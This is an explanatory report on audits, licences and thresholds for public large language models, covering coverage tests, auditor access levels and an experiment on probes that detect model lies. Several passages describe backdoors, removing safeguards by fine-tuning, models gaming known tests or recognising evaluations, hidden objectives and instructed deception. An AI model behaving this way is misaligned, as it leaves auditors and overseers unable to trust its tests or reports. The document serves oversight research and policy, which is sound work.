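# Audits, licences and international cooperation for public large language models

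## What is being audited and licensed, and by whom

Auditing and licensing let people outside an AI company check and limit the language models it offers to the public. In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to examine how the company builds, tests and guards its models, then reports whether the company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. A licence is government permission that a company needs to develop or release a model legally. A country can use either one alone, or combine them by licensing only companies that have passed an audit. International cooperation matters because a company often offers the same model in many countries, and each government must decide whether to trust another's checks or repeat them.

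A large language model is a computer program that answers text with text, and often also with code or actions on a computer. Its core is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then fits the model for use, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

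Inspectors can learn little about how a large language model will behave from reading the program's code, so they have to test the model. The expensive part of the product is a file of numbers. A thief can copy this file, and anyone who has it can run and alter the model.

The public mostly uses systems that developers have built around models. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Such systems often include filters that block harmful requests or answers. An auditor who tests only the model may therefore miss these filters, or fail to notice that the company has since switched them off.

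### Three ways the public gets a model

A company that offers a chatbot runs the model on its own computers, and the user sees only a text box. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. A regulator with the legal power to do so can order the company to take any of these steps, and a change on the company's machines reaches every user.

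A programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A travel agency might build its booking assistant this way. The weights stay with the developer, so a regulator can still have the model changed or withdrawn, but the developer knows less about how customers use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the host as having a narrow view of such uses. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own material. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm.

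Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. The host then loses every power on that list over each downloaded copy. Whoever has the file can strip out the safeguards, compress the model to run on cheaper machines, build it into other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Developers therefore cannot reverse a decision to publish, though they can still publish weights they have kept closed.

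Open weights also bring large benefits. Researchers can study the model directly, a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company, and speakers of small languages can adapt it to their needs. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, add that the largest models need so much computing power and skill that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This argument weakens over time as compression lets models run on less computing power. Even so, they conclude that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious warning levels in their pre-release tests, because nobody can tighten the controls afterwards. An authority can correct a mistake about a hosted model after release, but it has to check open weights before release to prevent harm.

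### Checks and permissions

An evaluation measures something, as when engineers drive a car into a wall and record what happens to the dummy. Testers evaluating a language model might count the security flaws it finds in a piece of software. Verification determines whether a particular statement is true. For example, an inspector at a filling station runs fuel into a measuring can to check that a litre on the meter is a litre in the can. With AI, the statement might be a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training.

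An audit is broader. A familiar example is an accounting firm's yearly examination of a company's books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of an AI developer as one in which outsiders, with deep and secure access to non-public information, verify the company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper also proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit gives.

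Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, classifies audits only as verification. It sensibly excludes audit duties that don't specify what the auditor examines, since a company could meet such a duty with almost any document. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, requires an audit to have an independent auditor, use a standard systematically, and examine the whole system for risks that arise at that level. Over half of the documents it reviews specify no role for the auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. Most of these documents are proposals or concepts, so the figures describe a young research field better than they describe working auditors. Still, when a company announces an audit, readers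 have reason to ask who did it and what standard they used.

A separate set of words concerns what a company owes to an authority.

- Notification means telling the authority something and carrying on, as a doctor reports a case of measles to the health office.
- Registration puts a person, company or product on an official list, as parents register a birth. If the authority may refuse the entry, and nobody may operate without one, registration works as a licence.
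- Certification is a qualified body's statement that a product meets a standard, like the safety mark on an electric kettle. It can be voluntary, and manufacturers still pay for it when customers avoid products without the mark.
- A licence is permission that a person must have before acting. Driving without one is an offence, and the state can take it away.

In software, "licence" also means the terms on which an owner lets others use a program. Meta's Llama models come with this kind of licence, which is unrelated to government approval.

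### From the developer to the foreign regulator

The developer trains the model and holds nearly all the evidence about it. An auditor examines some of that evidence through access to the model, internal records and interviews with staff, then reports its findings. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. The full report would then go to the developer's board and in some cases to a regulator, and the public would get a summary without the sensitive parts.

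An accreditor checks whether the auditing firm is competent and independent, and can withdraw its approval if the firm does poor work. The regulator writes the rules, receives reports and punishes breaches. Under a licensing system, it also decides whether the model may go on sale. A foreign regulator assessing the same model has less access to the people who made it. It can accept the first country's audit, ask for more, or start again. Governments also run testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examine models before release but do not license them.

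Suppose a company in California trains a chatbot called Heron and wants to offer it in the United States, France and China. During training, the company's own staff test the model and write a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks. An auditor already has work to do at this stage, because thieves can steal the weights and employees can use the model before its public release.

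Heron needs no licence in the United States. The company may share it with federal evaluators under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order created a voluntary arrangement and ruled out being read as authority for compulsory licensing. A voluntary request can still delay a release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it, then opened it to the public on July 9, 2026. The independent auditor's role comes from Illinois state law.

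To offer Heron in France, the company deals mainly with the European Commission, which supervises the largest general-purpose models across the European Union. The company notifies the Commission of the model and documents its risks, but does not wait for permission. The Commission can later demand information, run its own tests on the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. As the foreign regulator in this example, the Commission must also judge how far to rely on an American auditor's work.

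In China, a company must submit a safety assessment to the internet regulator and have the filing accepted before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The process is formally a registration, but it works as a licence.

If the company also publishes Heron's weights, people in all three countries can download the file from a server anywhere. A European order to withdraw the model binds the company but doesn't stop people from running their copies, and a Chinese refusal keeps the official service closed but doesn't remove the file from private computers. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

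### Harms, and why outsiders look for them

Brundage and colleagues sort the harms that an audit should catch into four groups. Misuse covers people who use a model for cyberattacks, fraud or making biological and chemical weapons. Unintended behaviour covers systems that do damage nobody asked for, such as permanently deleting important files, and systems that escape human control. Failures of information security include the theft of weights, which would give a thief a leading model without the developer's restrictions. Effects on users include emotional dependence on a chatbot and encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log, and found that it covered everything except cases that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. A log of past incidents cannot show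 whether the list covers harms that have not happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills and the effects of AI on the economy. According to Brundage and colleagues, the frontier AI laws of California and New York omit effects on users, so an auditor who checked a company against those laws alone would not look for those effects.

Developers already test for many of these harms. Outsiders distrust the results because the company that judges whether a model is safe loses money and market position if it delays the release, and its managers can press safety staff to sign off early. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system that left too much certification to the manufacturer. Publishing more of the evidence would only partly help. Some of it would assist attackers,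 such as details of how a model might contribute to a chemical weapon, and some is a trade secret. Much of the rest needs an expert to interpret it. An auditor can read such material in confidence and publish a conclusion. This addresses the conflict of interest but does not make the tests any better. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that building evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know remains very hard.

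### From the 2023 debate to the first audit duties

The idea of licensing AI models became widely known in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable ones. In July, the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed giving regulators the power to audit developers, directly or through third parties, and to require reports from them.

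Within months, Stanford HAI's policy brief *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) objected that a licensing system would need its own agency, clear criteria for who must apply, and standards for testing before sale, all of which would take months or years to set up. The burden might also fall hardest on small firms and leave the market to a few rich ones. The brief applied many of these concerns to registration, disclosure and auditing as well. Its companion article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), examined whether each of the four measures was technically and institutionally feasible.

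American states pursued audits of models but not licences. On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, to undergo a yearly independent audit. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the law otherwise resembles earlier ones in California and New York. California and Virginia began work the same year on who may act as an auditor, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that had offered advice on the wording of the Illinois bill. In September 2026, Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

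## Which models and companies the rules cover

A law that requires audits or licences needs a test for which developers it covers. Legislators have used or proposed four tests: how much computing went into training the model, how large the company is, what the model can do, and whether the company offers the model to the public. Several laws combine them.

### Counting training operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Laws state it as a power of ten, so 10^25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. For many models, two numbers give a good estimate:

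training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold of California, New York and Illinois. Suppose also that Heron, the imaginary Californian chatbot, has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds.

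The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used can check its claim this way. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have crossed the EU threshold.

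Regulators like training compute as a measure because developers can calculate it easily and early. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute tracks capability closely among models of the same type, and that a high threshold keeps small developers outside the rules. Companies plan their computing before training starts, so the EU can require them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished.

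The EU and the three US states use compute thresholds differently. In the EU, a model above 10^25 is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than that, but can't rely on its safety filters to make the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In the three US states, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, and how capable or dangerous a model is doesn't affect whether it is covered.

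### What the count misses

The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. If Heron had a trillion parameters but used 50 billion of them per token, training it on the same text would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU threshold. This version would probably be weaker than the dense Heron, but stronger than a dense model trained with the same number of operations. A fixed number of operations therefore produces a more capable model than it did when most large models were dense.

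Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards its successes, has a similar effect. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model trained this way. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

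They also list questions that a law must settle before anyone can measure the computing used to train a model, such as whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts, or the computing that generated artificial training text. The EU guidelines count the computing used to generate such text if the text is not publicly available, including samples the developer discards, but leave out failed experiments. States that answer these questions differently could disagree about whether the same model is covered.

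In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model inherits much of the large one's skill, but the EU guidelines do not count the large model's training toward the small model's total. New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The bill it first passed covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold alone.

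A model can also do better on hard problems if its operator lets it work longer on each answer. This takes more computing when the model is used, which none of the thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares count. Two copies of the same model can therefore have quite different abilities, even though they took the same amount of computing to train.

Developers can exploit these gaps. *Beyond Training* cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more computing power for each answer. A developer could also exceed the threshold and hide it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that advances in distributed training might let someone spread a huge run over many small, unmonitored groups of chips.

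Fixed thresholds also become too broad as computing gets cheaper. Ordinary models cross them, and regulators spend time on developers far behind the frontier. The European Commission can adjust the EU thresholds itself. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

### Company size

The three state laws use revenue to sort developers into two groups. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has some duties. A "large frontier developer" has more, and in Illinois these include the yearly audit. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot get under it by splitting itself up.

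Revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. New York's original bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. A laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells little would have met the old test but is now exempt from the heavier duties.

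The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, classifies developers by both revenue and AI development spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a large developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A very large one would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Because a company must meet both thresholds, a laboratory with few sales could avoid the upper tiers. The summary mentions that officials could raise the thresholds, but not that they could lower them, which they would need to do to cover a small company with a dangerous model.

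Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company alone, not on its models. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. They argue that many dangers do not come from a single model. For example, a rival could steal a valuable training method, an employee could sabotage security, or dozens of small models could work together as one system. The leading companies also change more slowly than their products, and legislators can follow company spending more easily than training techniques.

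They compare AI companies with banks, which American law often regulates as whole firms, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products it regulates one by one. Nothing a drug maker does makes a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, but a bank's failure can make a sound financial product risky overnight. The comparison fits hosted chatbots, which companies keep changing, but it fits open weights less well because the developer's later conduct cannot make a downloaded file safer.

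Ball and Ramakrishnan worry little about companies splitting up to stay under a spending threshold, since courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to many smaller developers, whom a high threshold would miss, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it. California's legislators similarly acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

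Rules that cover whole companies suit audits, because much of what an auditor examines, such as security and decision-making, belongs to the company. But a regulator that covered only companies that spend heavily would need another way to cover a small developer with a dangerous model.

### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to measure what regulators care about. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes this approach for its voluntary reviews. It directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will qualify, though it can ask the government. A model that could help someone make a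 biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

Brundage and colleagues also define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They acknowledge that this misses specialised models that score poorly overall but are dangerous in one field. They explain that laws usually rely on computing or money instead because these are easier to administer and companies can predict whether they will be covered.

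Capability tests also come late, since a model may acquire a dangerous skill during training, when the skill is hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding such a skill brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it.

### Offered to the public

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model or the company. They therefore apply even to small chatbots that would fall below every compute threshold. They do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, even its most powerful ones, and a company can avoid the rules by not serving the public in mainland China.

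The EU's test of being "placed on the market" is wider, covering programming interfaces, downloads, apps and internal use that is essential to a service for others. If a developer outside Europe clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company takes on the developer's duties. California's definition applies as soon as a company starts training a frontier model, so it also covers models that are never released to the public.

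Public availability could also be a matter of degree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests counting each model's commercial users to identify the models that many businesses depend on.

| Rule | Training operations | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Above 10^23, as a guideline | Generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text; can do a wide range of tasks | In force |
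| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25, as a presumption | Or the Commission designates the model | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Large developer: revenue above $500 million | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Large developer: $500 million in revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Large developer: revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
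| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Above 10^26 | None | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Bill |
| China's generative AI rules | None | Offered to the public in mainland China | In force |
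| Executive Order 14409 | None | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary |

### Changed models and open weights

Developers often update their models. The EU guidelines treat everything a developer does to its own model after the main pre-training run begins as part of the same model's life, so the developer's duties continue. California requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial, which leaves much of the definition to them. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official set the criteria.

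If someone other than the original provider modifies a model, the EU guidelines treat them as the provider of a new model when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations, more than the entire training of the 400-billion-parameter model took. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently cross the threshold, and says it chose the threshold mainly with future growth in mind.

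Anyone who doesn't know Heron's total and cannot estimate it would instead use a third of the EU threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. This limit is twelve times stricter, so a developer that publishes its training figure helps those who modify its model.

When a model's weights are open, the provider is the developer that uploads them, not the site that hosts them. The EU exempts some openly licensed models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Models also don't qualify if their licence forbids commercial use or requires special permission above a certain number of users. If Heron's developer published the weights, it would still have to assess and reduce the model's risks.

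Suppose a stranger then removes Heron's safeguards with a little fine-tuning and posts the result. The stranger has used too little computing power to become a provider under the EU guidelines, and Heron's developer did not make the altered version. So nobody may be directly responsible for that version under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, though other laws could still apply to the stranger.

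The US state laws leave a similar gap. Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. California's definition refers to computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude someone who only fine-tunes Heron. But the law also counts the original training run towards a model's total computing, so a court might disagree.

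All these laws apply to the original developer, so its tests before release need to cover what other people could do with the model file. The developer can fine-tune a copy to remove the safeguards, then measure what the altered model can do. OpenAI studied this kind of risk in its open-weight gpt-oss model by fine-tuning it to increase certain dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues report that outside experts reviewed drafts of the risk assessment and recommended changes.

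## What an auditor has to be shown

An auditor needs more than a chat window to find out what outsiders could do with a model after removing its safeguards. Access can range from the model's answers to its weights, and extend to the company's records and staff. Deeper access lets an auditor answer more questions but exposes more of the company's secrets, so auditors and developers disagree about how much an audit needs.

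### From outputs to weights

An auditor with black-box access sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. To check whether Heron would help someone attack a water company's computers, an auditor might ask it a thousand questions on the subject and count the useful answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this access the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access gives concrete evidence about the system under audit and works for any kind of model.

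Refusals are hard to interpret, though. Heron may not know how to attack the computers, its safety training may make it refuse, or a separate filter may block the answer. A developer can help the auditor tell these apart without giving access to the model's internals. It can supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, switch off the filters, and show the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as black-box access, so two black-box audits can differ greatly in depth.

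Before writing each word or piece of a word, a model calculates a probability for every possible continuation. These probabilities show what the model might have written. Suppose a model would begin giving harmful instructions once in every 10,000 times it was asked a particular question. An auditor who reads only the text could ask that question a thousand times and never see it happen, but the probabilities can reveal the risk.

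Activations, the numbers that a network's units produce while processing a text, help an auditor find out what information the model has picked up, even if it doesn't appear in the answer. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. An auditor could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but this would cover only the questions asked. If nothing in the activations distinguished the two users, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. A capable model might well fail this test and still be fair, since it can register a user's politics without changing its answers.

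Full white-box access also lets an auditor inspect and alter the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would affect the output. A program can use the gradients to find inputs that defeat the safeguards, often apparent gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing and see whether it still has a dangerous skill. In experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, removing the refusals took only a small number of harmful examples. If a lightly fine-tuned Heron can plan the attack, its safety training probably hid the skill without removing it.

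Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit, mainly because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They could easily miss a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that triggers harmful behaviour. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and ask when an auditor should have more.

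*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game by Anthropic researchers in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

### Training data, safeguards and company records

Training data helps an auditor explain a test result. If the test questions were in Heron's training text, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers. If the developer says that it removed papers on making viruses more dangerous, the auditor can search the data to check. Developers can overlook a lot in their own data. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had missed.

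An auditor with direct access to the safeguards can test each one separately, for example by measuring what share of harmful requests a filter catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. The auditor can then check logs to see whether the filter was running on the relevant days. Records of computing use can also point to a model that the company trained but did not mention.

Governance records, such as board minutes, approval emails and decision logs, show who decided to release a model and what they knew. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its safety framework to finish testing before any release. An approval email dated a week before the test report would show that the developer broke this promise, and an auditor could not learn this by testing the model.

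Staff interviews cover what nobody wrote down, such as whether a tester felt pressured to sign off early. Brundage and colleagues also list walkthroughs of a process, attendance at meetings and casual conversations with employees. Staff may be less than candid to protect their jobs, so interviews are most useful when the auditor can check them against the records.

The timing of an auditor's access also matters. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues against examining only the final version of a model shortly before release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and much of the risk depends on how its staff monitor it and respond to trouble. Models can also recognise some tests as tests, which makes the results less informative. Apollo was preparing to place its own staff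 inside AI companies, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about internal use holds whoever does the testing. Auditors can lack even basic access after something goes wrong. According to Goyal and colleagues, the evaluator METR could not query the main model involved when it investigated a 2026 hacking incident at OpenAI.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access for dangerous-capability tests into three levels, each of which includes the ones above it in the table.

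| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, versions without safety training or filters | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Word probabilities, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, responses of the filters | Settings for tools and text generation, detailed test methods | Significant jumps in capability |
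| AL3 | Activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning, the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | Very large jumps in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

They drew up the levels to define the "appropriate" access for outside evaluators that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for but doesn't specify. They read AL1 as the minimum the code requires, though they acknowledge that other readings are possible. They also think companies could clearly provide AL2. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Brundage and colleagues likewise associate white-box access with the higher AI Assurance Levels.

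Time limits what an auditor can do with any of this. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an auditor can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that fail, and can make little use of a thousand pages of documentation.

The three levels leave out board minutes and staff interviews, so they are better suited to evaluating what a model can do than to auditing the company that built it.

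### An experiment on access, data and computing

Listing the methods that each kind of access allows is easier than measuring how much they improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this improvement. They built small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and trained them on examples with known answers. They varied how far into the audited model a probe had access, how many of the model's responses it received, and how many parameters the probe itself contained, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

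The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A lending model that approves 70% of one group and 50% of another has a gap of 0.2. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 responses for each estimate. More responses cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for moderately large probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from average outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

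In the second task, the auditor asks for the model's response to one input, and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to change the answer without looking odd. The researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers and queried each between 1 and 1,400 times. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

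Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored near 0.5, regardless of probe size or number of queries. Adding the raw number behind each prediction raised the average score by 0.08. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

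For the third task, lie detection, the researchers used four language models with downloadable weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model had instructions, which the probe could not see, either to tell the truth about a simple statement or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probes learned from 100 to 3,000 labelled exchanges. The largest ones achieved these average scores across the four models:

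| What the probe could see | 100 exchanges | 3,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the internal layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit of looking inside the model came from a single layer. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 exchanges.

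The resources could partly replace one another, but how well they did so depended on the model. For Mistral, 3,000 exchanges with word probabilities gave a better detector than 100 exchanges with access to an internal layer (0.88 against 0.85). For Gemma, the two performed equally well. For Qwen, the internal layer was far better (0.98 against 0.88). Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing together for each kind of audit. If a company refused an auditor access to a model's internals, the auditor could then ask for more queries instead.

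Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, say that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. They give the example of a backdoor, which is very hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. The two positions are compatible. More data helped the lie detectors because the text and probabilities already contained traces of the lies. It did not help probes given only yes-or-no predictions from a dishonest developer, because those predictions showed no sign of the switch. A backdoor also leaves no trace in the outputs if nobody has tried its trigger.

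The lie detectors also did badly when Goyal and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With all the layers and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model deliberately gives a wrong answer to a user with harmful aims, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. For some kinds of lie, deeper access made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to detect signs of the instruction to deceive. This is a serious problem for real auditors, because they will rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

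Other limits make the figures a poor basis for a legal standard. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input and were trained on artificial data. The lie detectors were trained on thousands of replies with reliable labels, which an auditor of a new model would seldom have. The experiments also tested no access beyond activations, so they did not measure the value of fine-tuning, training data, company records or interviews. They do show that asking for more access is not always an auditor's best choice.

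### Secrets, and ways to protect them

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Word probabilities can be enough to work out parts of a model's design, and a rival can train its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. Logs contain users' private conversations. People have also extracted passages of training data from models through ordinary queries. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole product, and a list of weaknesses in the filters would help people get past them.

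Companies also worry that auditors will reveal what they learn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) described talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, though both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may be the greater danger, since AI developers regularly recruit from one another. Even so, a person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Security measures cannot resolve that conflict, because it concerns what the auditor may tell others.

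Several protections are already in use. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and companies offer controlled interfaces that keep the weights on their own servers. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how these work.

On-site work began on a small scale in late 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will work inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site environment and "cool off" periods. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*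 describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

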